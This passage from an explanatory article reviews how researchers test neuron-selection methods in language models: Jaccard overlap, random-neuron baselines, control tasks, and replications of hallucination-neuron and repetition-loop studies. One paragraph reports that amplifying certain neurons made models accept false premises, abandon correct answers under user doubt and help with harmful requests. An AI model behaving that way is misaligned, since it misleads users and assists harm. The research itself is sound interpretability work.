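The overlap between two methods' selections depends on how many neurons each selects. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model of the audit, LRP and integrated gradients had a Jaccard overlap on MLP rows of 0.54 when each selected 20% of the rows for removal, and 0.60 when each selected 50%. But longer lists also overlap more by chance, and random selections would have an overlap of 0.11 at 20% and 0.33 at 50%. Subtracting chance overlap and dividing by the largest possible improvement over it gives 0.49 for the shorter lists and 0.40 for the longer ones, so by this measure the agreement gets worse. Averages over several cut-offs, such as the ones from BERT, hide changes of this kind.

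Differences in list length also limit the overlap. The three methods for finding language neurons selected 4,587, 1,814 and 2,972 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, so the Jaccard overlap between the largest and smallest lists cannot exceed 0.40. Cutting all lists to the same length removes this limit, but the common length may suit none of the methods.

Yao and colleagues instead set the cut-off by behaviour, going down the ranking until the selected neurons reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency for subject-verb agreement. The neuron counts are estimates because they search in powers of two and interpolate. In the model pythia-1b, this gave 42 neurons at training step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 were among the earlier 42, and 20 of them were among the later 41, but the Jaccard overlaps are only 0.50 and 0.48. Dividing the number of shared neurons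 by the size of the smaller set gives 100% and 95%, which shows that the lists differ mainly in length. These are snapshots of one model with one scoring method, but the same calculation applies when comparing two methods.

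## Does an accurate probe show that the right neurons were found?

Fan and colleagues used agreement between methods because they distrusted the usual way to validate a selection of neurons, which is to train a new classifier on only those neurons and measure how often it predicts the concept correctly. If a classifier can recognise nouns with 95% accuracy from 30 neurons, that would seem to show that those 30 neurons are the ones that encode nouns.

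But other neurons might have done just as well. To check this, Fan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the top neurons from four methods and on random neurons. Averaged over parts of speech and over the layers of BERT, its accuracy was:

| Source of the neurons | 30 neurons | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge probe | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Lasso probe | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
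| Probeless | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| IoU | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Random selection | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

A probe using 100 random neurons is as accurate as one using the top 30 neurons from Probeless, so an accuracy of 0.92 alone is not evidence that a method found the right neurons.

Fan and colleagues attribute the random neurons' high accuracy to the classifier's ability to memorise the task. This is probably only part of the explanation, because a linear classifier that separates one tag from the rest using 30 neurons has only 31 adjustable numbers, too few to memorise arbitrary answers for thousands of words. The information may also be so widely spread that almost any 30 neurons contain some of it. Fan and colleagues also object that the test favours methods based on probes. Ridge's lead fits this objection, but the lasso, also based on a probe, beats Probeless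 by at most 0.01.

### A task with random answers

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured memorisation separately for probes trained on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The real task was to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in a sentence. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word occurred, so "run" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. They then trained the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags, and tested it on new sentences.

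Grammar is no help with random tags. The probe can succeed only by recognising the word and recalling its tag, so its accuracy indicates how well it can memorise. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

In an invented example, a test set has 100 words and four possible tags, and 95 of the words also occurred in training. The random tags of the other five can't be predicted, so even a probe that memorised every training word would get only about 96 right on the control task, 95 from memory and about one by luck.

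| Probe and neurons (invented) | Real tags correct | Random tags correct | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small probe, 30 selected neurons | 92 | 60 | 32 |
| Large probe, the same 30 neurons | 94 | 90 | 4 |
| Small probe, 30 random neurons | 88 | 57 | 31 |

The large probe is slightly more accurate than the small one (94 versus 92), but it could have reached that score largely by memorising words. The small probe is much worse at memorising, so its score is better evidence that the neurons carry grammatical information.

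Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't help. On a harder task, predicting which other word each word depends on grammatically, the large probe was slightly better at the random version than at the real one.

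### What selectivity leaves open

Selectivity does not show whether a method selected the right neurons. In the invented example, selectivity is 32 for the selected neurons and 31 for the random ones, because both sets carry grammatical information that the small probe can use. The same probe gets four more real tags right with the selected neurons than with the random ones, and finding that advantage requires a random-neuron control.

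Selectivity also depends on the activations being probed. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right from ELMo's first layer but 65.2% (accuracy minus selectivity) from its second. The probe was the same, so the difference must come from the activations, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is harder to read from the second layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises the same problem for a probe that uses prompts. This probe got 74.5% of the random tags right, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that accuracy on a control task comes from the probe alone.

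Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to penalising memorisation at all. The best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for their selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at remembering words, and remembering words is part of knowing a language. They also argue that the question "does this layer encode grammar?" has a trivial answer. If no two words in context ever produce exactly the same activations, the activations identify the sentence and so contain all of its grammatical information. Layers can differ only in how easy that information is to extract.

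The same argument applies to small sets of neurons. If a single neuron took a different value for every word in every sentence, a powerful enough probe could in principle decode anything from it. The claim that a neuron encodes a concept is therefore meaningful only for a certain kind of probe, such as a linear one.

Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much of the task depends on the word alone. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT provided more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and always by less than 9%. Neurons that only help to identify common words could therefore do well on a part-of-speech probe.

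A control task tests only for the shortcut that its random labels follow. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a language model's written reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run. The likely shortcut here is position. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising only how early a state is. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, like the word-based control. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. This preserves each position's success rate, so a probe that reads only position should do equally well on real and shuffled labels. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels.

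### Shuffling the labels

Researchers more often shuffle labels across the whole dataset, so one occurrence of "run" may be labelled a verb and the next an adjective. A probe can still memorise its training examples, but this no longer helps it label new ones, so even a large probe's test accuracy should fall to chance. Full shuffling therefore can't replace a control task as a test of memorisation.

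Shuffling the labels can, however, reveal errors in the procedure. Suppose researchers use all their examples to choose the 30 best of 100,000 neurons, and only then set some examples aside for testing. Some neurons will match even random labels by luck, including the labels of the test examples. If the researchers shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the selection, accuracy will stay above chance, which reveals the mistake. They would miss it if they shuffled the labels only after selecting the neurons.

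Repeated shuffling also gives a significance test. If b of n shuffles score at least as well as the real labels, then

$$p=\frac{b+1}{n+1}$$

With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048.

### A good probe with bad neurons

Even without errors of this kind, a selection of neurons can look good because of the probe that evaluates it. Earlier studies typically used the same probe to rank neurons and to evaluate the ranking, so a high score could mean either that the ranking was good or that the probe could perform well with almost any neurons. Antverg and Belinkov call this confusion their first pitfall.

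To separate the effect of the ranking from that of the classifier, they tested seven rankings with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier. Three rankings came from a linear probe, the greedy Gaussian probe and Probeless. Another three reversed these, putting the supposedly least useful neurons first, and the last was random. They trained each classifier on the top k neurons of each ranking, with k up to 150. They repeated this for 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in multilingual BERT, covering nine languages, 13 attributes such as tense and gender, and layers 2, 7 and 12.

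When the classifier stayed the same, the forward ranking usually beat the random one, which beat the reversed one, so all three methods do find informative neurons. But when the classifier changed too, this expected order did not hold in about half of the combinations.

In some of these, the Gaussian classifier did better with random or even reversed neurons than the linear classifier did with its own best ones. Antverg and Belinkov attribute this to memorisation, because the Gaussian classifier was less selective once it had enough neurons. Most part-of-speech combinations are in this group. Many parts of speech, such as pronouns, consist of a few very common words, which makes memorisation especially useful.

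In other combinations, the linear classifier using neurons chosen at random or from a reversed ranking beat the Gaussian classifier using its best neurons. Few or no informative neurons in these combinations followed a bell curve, so the Gaussian classifier modelled them badly. Its accuracy sometimes fell as it received more neurons, and could end up lower than if it had always guessed the most common answer.

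With few neurons, the linear classifier was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own, but with more neurons its own ranking worked better. Testing each ranking only with its own classifier could not have shown this. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the Gaussian method is good at finding a few very informative neurons but misses many others.

### Encoded and used

The second pitfall is to assume that the model uses whatever its neurons encode. To test for use, Antverg and Belinkov changed the selected neurons and let the remaining layers predict the word. Let q(z) be the mean activation vector for words with value z of an attribute, such as present tense. To push a word from z towards another value z′, they changed each selected neuron i by

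$$h_i\leftarrow h_i+\alpha_i\big(q_i(z')-q_i(z)\big)$$

The coefficient α is 8 for the neuron ranked first and decreases down the ranking. They call this translation, in the geometric sense.

An intervention on tense should change the tense and nothing else. Their measure, "correct lemma, wrong value" (CLWV), is the share of all predictions that keep the word's dictionary form but change the attribute. When the input is "makes", "made" counts as a success, while "make" doesn't, because it is still present tense, and "prepared" doesn't because it is a different verb. As they changed more neurons, CLWV rose and then levelled off. The table gives its value at that point in layer 12, with the number of changed neurons in brackets:

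| Attribute | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 0.51 (60) | 0.41 (120) | 0.46 (30) |
| Spanish number | 0.23 (150) | 0.16 (140) | 0.40 (80) |
| Spanish gender | 0.26 (130) | 0.16 (110) | 0.35 (60) |
| French number | 0.07 (110) | 0.11 (150) | 0.33 (120) |

The full results for multilingual BERT cover 24 combinations of attribute, language and layer. Probeless had the highest CLWV in 19 of them, the linear ranking in five and the Gaussian ranking in none. Yet with small sets of neurons, the Gaussian ranking gave the best probe accuracy, and Probeless was usually behind the other two. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the neurons that encode an attribute overlap with those the model uses for it, but are not the same. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, Probeless led in only 11 combinations and the linear ranking in eight, with five ties,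 and the Gaussian ranking again never came first.

This test may favour Probeless. The intervention changes each neuron in proportion to the difference between two means, and Probeless ranks neurons by that same difference. For an attribute with two values, no other ranking produces a larger total change with the same number of neurons. Some of Probeless's advantage could therefore come from changing the neurons more. Its interventions also caused more errors overall, as larger changes would. A fairer comparison would give every ranking the same total change.

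Whether neurons seem to be used also depends on the intervention. Translating the top 50 Probeless neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 changed 49% of the predictions, and 37% of all predictions changed in the intended way. Ablating the same 50 neurons by setting them to zero caused errors in only 1% of predictions, none of the intended kind, so ablation alone would have made these neurons seem unused.

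### Random neurons in recent studies

Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, treat the two questions separately. Their preprint studies three ways language models misuse external tools such as search engines: calling a tool when none is suitable, failing to call one they need, and calling the right tool with wrong arguments. For each type of failure, they take the 3% of MLP neurons that contribute most to their layers' outputs in failed cases, add the corresponding 3% from correct cases, and train an L1 probe on the combined set.

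They measure detection by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random failure a higher score than a random correct case. Chance is 0.5. Across six models the probes reached between 0.86 and 1.00, which would once have passed as proof that the method had found the relevant neurons. But they also trained probes on random neurons, with the same number from each layer. The results for Qwen3-4B, the model they tested with ten random draws, were:

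| Failure | Neurons | AUROC, selected | AUROC, random (mean) | Range of random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded call | 13,440 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.993–0.995 |
| Unneeded call | 45 | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.980–0.997 |
| Missing call | 15,736 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Missing call | 55 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.995–1.000 |
| Wrong arguments | 11,126 | 0.886 | 0.874 | 0.863–0.882 |
| Wrong arguments | 152 | 0.841 | 0.801 | 0.770–0.825 |

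Ke and colleagues therefore don't claim that their neurons detect failures better than random ones. Their caution is clearly right for unneeded and missing calls. For wrong arguments, the selected neurons beat all ten random draws in both rows, though with ten draws p can't be lower than 1/11, or 0.09. The way they select neurons may explain the small differences. Neurons' average contributions in failed and correct cases were correlated at 0.946, so the method mostly picks neurons that contribute a lot in both.

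They then tested whether the neurons could control the behaviour. Changing the neurons that the probe weighted most heavily had no more effect than the controls did (p = 0.238). They had more success with directions computed from all the selected neurons. Each direction was the difference between the neurons' average contributions in correct and failed cases. When no tool was available, Qwen3-4B still tried to call one on 53% of prompts. Adding the direction to the MLP outputs cut this to 11%, while a direction from matched random neurons raised it to 58%.

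The control with matched random neurons keeps the labels but changes the neurons, so its direction can still contain some of the difference between failed and correct cases. Shuffling the labels keeps the neurons but produces a direction that no longer reflects that difference. Ke and colleagues shuffled the labels for these directions, usually with 20 permutations, but not for the detection probe. They report that the shuffled directions did not reproduce the effect, but give no separate figures.

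Other recent preprints also find that random neurons do well. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of false medical statements by language models, random sets of neurons reached AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.86. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses a lasso to select neurons, then trains new ridge probes on them and on random sets, with results averaged over 30 seeds. Even very small random sets carried information about whether a sentence was grammatical, but the advantage of the lasso-selected neurons grew as the sets became smaller.

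The number of neurons also mattered in *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which detects factual errors from neuron activations and compares each selection with 250 random sets from the same layers. On the question set TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average for all three models at every size from 4 to 256. In another comparison, they beat it only up to 64 neurons for Mistral and 128 for Llama, and at no size for Qwen. If information is spread over many neurons, a large random set will contain enough of it to match a careful selection, so a difference that is clear at 16 neurons can disappear at 256.

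## Does the same method pick the same neurons when it is run again?

A search can select neurons that beat random ones and still select different neurons when it is run again. Researchers have checked this most closely for neurons linked to hallucination, the tendency of language models to give fluent but false answers. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict when it will hallucinate. Nine months later, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* and added five checks on whether it had found particular neurons or only some of many that would work. Both papers are preprints.

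### The original claim

Gao and colleagues studied six open models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. They asked a model each TriviaQA question ten times, with random sampling, and kept only questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. Refusals such as "I don't know" did not count as wrong answers. This left 1,000 questions of each kind and removed answers that were right or wrong only by chance.

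Another language model, GPT-4o, then marked the words in each response that carried the answer. For every neuron j and every token t, Gao and colleagues computed how much the neuron contributed to the output of its layer:

$$\mathrm{CETT}_{j,t}=\frac{\lVert h_t^{(j)}\rVert}{\lVert h_t\rVert}$$

Here h is the MLP's output vector, and h^j is the part that comes from neuron j. If that part has length 0.3 and the whole vector has length 6, the score is 0.05. Lengths are never negative, so the score measures the size of a neuron's contribution but not its direction.

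They averaged the scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over all other tokens. They then trained an L1 probe to separate the answer tokens of false responses from everything else, including the answer tokens of true responses. This excludes neurons that are active whenever the model names something. They called the neurons with positive weights "H-Neurons".

The number of neurons selected depends on the strength of the L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the strength that maximized the sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's TriviaQA score with the selected neurons suppressed. This left about 35 of 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google.

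The test used one response per question and equal numbers of true and false responses, so guessing would give 50%. In Gemma 3 4B, the H-Neurons classified 76.9% of TriviaQA responses correctly, compared with 62.0% for the same number of random neurons. Although the probe was trained only on TriviaQA, it also beat random neurons on the biomedical questions of BioASQ (71.0% against 56.0%) and the web questions of NQ-Open (70.7% against 59.7%). The one clear failure among the six models was in Llama 3.1 8B, where the H-Neurons reached 43.1% on questions about things that don't exist, which is worse than guessing.

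Gao and colleagues also multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, follow misleading text in the prompt, abandon a correct answer when the user doubted it, or help with a harmful request. The researchers call this over-compliance and regard hallucination as one form of it. The experiment did not measure whether the models stated fewer falsehoods.

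### Repeating the search

Cavus and colleagues used Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. They fitted a separate probe for each of the three question sets, starting from 2,000 questions in each.

They changed parts of the method. They kept the penalty at a fixed value and accepted every neuron with a non-zero weight, positive or negative. They also counted refusals as wrong answers, so a question that the model declined all ten times was put in the hallucination group. Gao and colleagues had left such questions out. The new search found far fewer neurons, between 4 and 10 in Gemma.

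Prediction still worked, with AUROCs in Gemma of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open, and slightly lower values in MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues say that two of these results exceed the original ones, but they compare different quantities. Their figure is the AUROC minus 0.5, while the original figure is the accuracy of H-Neurons minus the accuracy of random neurons. Comparing accuracies for the probe trained on TriviaQA is fairer. These were 71% on TriviaQA, 78% on BioASQ and 65% on NQ-Open in the new study, against 77%, 71% and 71% in the original. This comparison is also rough, because the two studies labelled their test answers differently, but it suggests that the method predicted about as well as it did originally.

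The checks on the neurons themselves went less well:

| Question set | Neurons selected | With a close correlate | Mean bootstrap Jaccard | Also selected by L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

The TriviaQA row comes from a second run of the experiment. The run behind the AUROC of 0.811 had selected nine neurons.

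Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close correlate, meaning a neuron outside the selection whose scores correlated with theirs at more than 0.7 in either direction. The strongest correlation for each selected neuron ranged from 0.613 to 0.973. At 0.973, one neuron accounts for 95% of the variation in the other, so the two are nearly interchangeable, but at 0.7 it accounts for only about half.

The study doesn't report how often ordinary neurons have a close correlate. With almost 350,000 candidates, perhaps most do. In that case, the 19 out of 22 result would reflect Gemma's activations in general rather than a weakness specific to the L1 probe. It would still count against the idea that these 22 neurons hold information found nowhere else.

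For the bootstrap, Cavus and colleagues fitted the probe to five resampled training sets. Resampling changes the data quite a lot, because each set contains about 63% of the original examples, some more than once, and two sets share only about 40% of the original examples. On TriviaQA, the five selections had a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.47, which is equivalent to two lists of ten neurons sharing six or seven.

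Cavus and colleagues treat a Jaccard overlap below 0.7 as a warning, and all three question sets fall below it. They say their thresholds are rules of thumb. The 0.7 threshold is stricter for short lists. Replacing one neuron in a list of ten gives an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82, which passes, but replacing one in a list of four gives 3/5, or 0.60, which fails. Five resamples give ten pairs to compare, but the pairs reuse the same five fits, so the averages are uncertain. The difference between 0.45 and 0.47 is certainly meaningless, and even BioASQ's 0.69 is too close to 0.7 to be confident that it falls below the threshold.

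In a separate preprint, *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) found similar instability with many more neurons. They searched for H-Neurons in five models and six subject areas, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and retrained each of the 60 probes with five random seeds. The mean Jaccard overlap was 0.467, and the averages for single probes ranged from 0.351 to 0.640. For lists of equal length, 0.467 means that about 64 of every 100 neurons recur. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as confirmation that the neurons reflect a genuine signal, which is reasonable for the list as a whole because random lists would share almost nothing. But more than a third of a typical list changes with the seed, so one run isn't enough to support claims about individual neurons.

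Cavus and colleagues then replaced the L1 penalty with L2 and took the same number of neurons from the top of the new ranking. Only three of the 22 original neurons were among them. Correlation between neurons can cause this, as in the example of the two identical neurons. Suppose 20 near-copies carry one signal that needs a total weight of 2. L1 may put all of it on a single copy, while L2 gives each copy about 0.1. A single neuron that carries a weaker signal with a weight of 0.5 then outranks all 20 under L2. Neither list is the correct one. The comparison also uses a strict cutoff, so on TriviaQA a neuron selected by L1 counts as a disagreement even if L2 ranks it eleventh out of 348,160.

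### One shared neuron

The fifth check compares the neurons selected across question sets and models. In Gemma, the selections for TriviaQA and BioASQ share four neurons, those for TriviaQA and NQ-Open share one, and those for BioASQ and NQ-Open share none.

Cavus and colleagues call the single neuron shared by TriviaQA and NQ-Open a significant overlap. The calculation is short enough to do by hand. There are 10 neurons in one set and 4 in the other, which makes 40 possible pairs. If both sets were random draws from 348,160 neurons, each pair would match with probability 1/348,160. The chance of at least one match is therefore about

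$$\frac{10\times 4}{348{,}160}\approx 0.0001$$

The Jaccard overlap of the same two sets is

$$\frac{1}{10+4-1}=\frac{1}{13}\approx 0.077$$

The match is very unlikely to come from random drawing, but nine of the ten TriviaQA neurons and three of the four NQ-Open neurons have no counterpart. A small p-value can rule out that the selections are unrelated without showing that they agree.

The p-value assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be picked. If only 400 neurons contribute enough for an L1 probe to pick them, the probability of at least one match by chance rises to about 10%.

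The neuron lists for TriviaQA and BioASQ have a Jaccard overlap of 0.286. Part of the difference between them comes from unstable selection within each dataset, since lists from new samples of TriviaQA overlap with each other at only 0.47, and those from new samples of BioASQ at 0.69. For TriviaQA and NQ-Open, the overlap also cannot exceed 0.40 because the lists differ in length.

The probes transferred to other question sets better than the neuron lists did. Each of the three predicted hallucination above chance on both of the other sets, with AUROCs between 0.626 and 0.868. The NQ-Open probe reached 0.809 on BioASQ, although the neurons selected on NQ-Open and BioASQ do not overlap. This is strong evidence that different neurons can give access to the same information. However, the probes would not have worked as detectors on new question sets without adjustment. At their original decision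 thresholds, the NQ-Open probe classified BioASQ answers with a balanced accuracy of only 54%, and the BioASQ probe was at chance on both other sets.

Three of the neurons selected in Gemma on TriviaQA were also selected in MedGemma on BioASQ. One of them, neuron 4146 in layer 16, was also selected in Gemma on BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues suggest it as a target for further experiments, but they did not test it alone, and it may have been selected only because it was the most convenient member of a group of correlated neurons.

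*Readable but Not Controllable*, the study of false medical statements, made a smaller change, to the position in the text where it measured activations. The top 50 neurons at different token positions had Jaccard overlaps between 0.004 and 0.032, so at most about three of the 50 were the same. The researchers argue that the signal is still present in different neurons, because a measure of how similarly two sets of activations arrange the examples gave values between 0.86 and 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. They give a random baseline for the neuron overlap but not for this measure. Large random groups of neurons from one layer might arrange the examples just as similarly, so the high values do not show that the shared pattern is related to hallucination.

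### Does switching the neurons off do anything special?

The remaining check of the five is a control that uses random neurons from the same layers, in the same numbers. Cavus and colleagues multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by 0, 1 or 2 and measured the share of 500 new questions answered correctly, with five seeds.

| Model and questions | Neurons switched off | Unchanged | Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
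|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 0.472 | 0.496 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 0.477 | 0.486 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

Switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in Gemma (12 of 500 questions) and 0.9 points in MedGemma (four or five questions). Both changes are statistically significant (p < 0.001 and p = 0.026), and Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random ones.

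The results support a weaker claim than this. The significance tests compare the model with and without the selected neurons, but they don't include the random neurons. In Gemma, intervening on random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half the effect of the selected neurons. In MedGemma, it raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the 0.9-point drop from the selected neurons. Since random neurons can change accuracy that much, the 0.9-point drop is not remarkable.

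Switching these neurons off produced fewer correct answers, not more, as we would expect if they promoted hallucination. Perhaps the models refused more often, which Cavus and colleagues counted as a wrong answer. That would fit the over-compliance theory, but the results do not separate refusals from false answers. The intervention may instead have damaged the models a little, since doubling the activations lowered accuracy too. Cavus and colleagues didn't test other abilities, and they acknowledge that general damage could explain the result.

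Other attempts found no clear effect. When Vaddi and Vaddi set their H-Neurons to zero in three models, the hallucination rate changed by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316). In *Readable but Not Controllable*, interventions on selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% interval for the difference was −0.0002 to 0.0096. These results don't refute the original experiment, which measured over-compliance rather than factual accuracy.

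The evidence still supports the H-Neurons claim that a few neurons can predict hallucination about as well as Gao and colleagues reported, but not the claim that hallucination is located in these neurons in particular. Cavus and colleagues reach the same conclusion about localisation, although they tested only two closely related models.

### Unstable rankings, useful edits

A ranking can be far less stable than the H-Neurons and still lead to something that works. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's Gemma 4 models, which sometimes get stuck repeating themselves when they write long lists. When asked for all 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" 41 times.

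To find neurons that sustain a repetition loop, the researchers recorded a run in which the model got stuck. They used activation times gradient to estimate how much each neuron in one layer raised or lowered the probability of the repeated token. Later they recorded six loops in each of two models, E4B and 31B, and ranked the neurons again for each recording.

The rankings hardly agreed between different recordings of the same prompt. The rank correlation averaged 0.056 in E4B and 0.122 in 31B, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Removing whole layers to see which mattered most was no more consistent, as the most important layer in the new recordings never matched the layer originally chosen for editing.

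These correlations understate how well the rankings agree on the top neurons, because they cover every neuron in the layer. Most of these neurons probably have almost no effect on the loop, so their order is noise. The overlap between the top 100 neurons was 0.097 in E4B and 0.205 in 31B. An E4B layer has 10,240 neurons, so two random lists of 100 would share about one neuron, or 1%. The lists agree far more than they would by chance, but most of their members still differ.

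Lazaridis and colleagues nevertheless used the rankings to choose neurons for permanent edits. In E4B they set three neurons to zero, and in 31B they did so with 1,062. They tested the finished edits with new random seeds on four reworded versions of the original prompts and two new ones:

| Model | Loops before the edit | Loops after | Did the edit beat all five random edits? |
|---|---|---|---|
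| E2B | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 | Only with reasoning switched off |
| E4B | 18 of 96 | 2 of 96 | Yes |
| 26B | 9 of 96 | 6 of 96 | No |
| 31B | 13 of 96 | 3 of 96 | Only with reasoning switched on |

Each random edit changed the same number of units, in the same layers and in the same way. In 26B the units are "experts", larger blocks that the network switches on as needed. With reasoning switched off, 31B had no loops before any edit, so an edit could not reduce them.

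In E4B, random edits left loops in 13% of runs with reasoning and 17% without it, while the chosen edit left them in 4% and 0%, so the choice of neurons clearly mattered in that model. It is less certain how far the result extends, because every loop occurred on the reworded prompts and none on the two new ones, with or without the edit. When Lazaridis and colleagues allowed for the small number of prompts, each model's uncertainty interval included zero improvement.

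The edit in the paper's title did worst when tested on new runs. Reversing the sign of one neuron in E2B removed all 13 loops in the runs the researchers had used to choose it. In new runs, it removed 5 of the 6 loops but caused 3 others, leaving 4. The E2B result in the table comes from editing two neurons, which also made the model leave more lists incomplete.

Unstable rankings can still lead to edits that work. Lazaridis and colleagues used the rankings only to propose candidates. They then tried many edits, let the model write complete answers, and kept the edits that reduced loops. A ranking is good enough for this purpose if some useful neurons are near the top, even when those neurons differ between runs.

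Suppose 50 neurons in a layer can help sustain a loop, and a random ten of them rank in the top 100 in each recording. Two recordings will share only about two of these neurons, but each will still yield ten candidates worth trying. Something like this seems to happen in E2B. Setting its three top-ranked neurons to zero cut the loops from 13 to 4, and in the runs that still failed, the model got stuck on other constellations, so other neurons could evidently sustain loops too.

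The loops also differ between prompts. When listing episodes of the TV series *Firefly*, 31B tends to repeat "The Message", and for *The Wire*, "The Detail". With reasoning switched on, it got stuck in 13 of 64 runs. Removing only neurons that ranked high for both prompts left 9 to 11 loops, while removing 1,000 neurons ranked high for one prompt and 100 for the other left none. The shared lists were much shorter, so the difference may be partly due to how many neurons were removed. Still, the result is a reason not to keep only the neurons that recur in every recording, since that could discard some that matter for one kind of loop.

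### Other settings and other training runs

Some variation comes from settings that papers mention only in passing. In 2020, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen found that many methods for explaining the decisions of image classifiers were very sensitive to their settings. Even a new random seed could change an explanation, and average accuracy scores did not reveal this. They studied which parts of an image matter rather than neurons, but the searches for H-Neurons have a similar weakness. Gao and colleagues tuned the L1 penalty and kept about 35 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, while Cavus and colleagues fixed it and kept at most ten. Even if all ten were among the 35, the Jaccard overlap would be only 0.29.

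Training a model again from a different random start changes much more. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. It paired neurons that were active on the same text, because neuron numbers don't correspond across training runs. Only 1 to 5% of neurons had a consistent counterpart in the other models. For most neurons, a claim about what the neuron does therefore can't be checked in a model from another training run.

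The overlap between Gemma and MedGemma is not an exception, because the two models are related by fine-tuning, which is further training that starts from existing weights. Gao and colleagues found similar continuity when they applied their probes to the base models from which their six chat models were trained. The H-Neurons still predicted hallucination better than chance, and in most of the models fine-tuning changed them less than it changed the average neuron.

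## Does a neuron's apparent meaning hold on other texts and prompts?

Even when every run selects the same neuron, its description may fit only the texts that researchers read when they wrote it. Researchers usually describe a neuron by reading the examples that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for neurons in BERT. When they repeated it on the same model with other texts, the neurons seemed to mean something different.

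### One neuron, three meanings

Neuron 221 is one of the 768 coordinates of BERT's last layer, which the researchers read at a marker that BERT places before every sentence. Among 164,246 Quora questions, those that activated the neuron most were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that activated it most began with a date and described historical events. The sentences from novels that activated it most were about people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

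To find out how common this is, the researchers showed annotators lists of ten sentences, each list from one of four datasets. Some lists contained the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen neuron. Others contained the top ten for a random direction, meaning a random weighted sum of all 768 activations, or ten sentences picked at random. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not which kind of list they were reading. Two people judged each list:

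| Kind of list | Lists | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Sentences that fit the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% | 6.8 of 10 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% | 6.9 of 10 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% | 5.1 of 10 |

Annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons, so a clear pattern among a neuron's top sentences is no evidence that the neuron has a special role. The patterns also didn't carry over to other texts. The average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets, though this average is probably based on only a few neurons, because the 25 lists come from all four datasets together. Some patterns also depended on the annotator, as one found 0.56 patterns per neuron or direction and another found 1.6.

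### Why the strongest activations mislead

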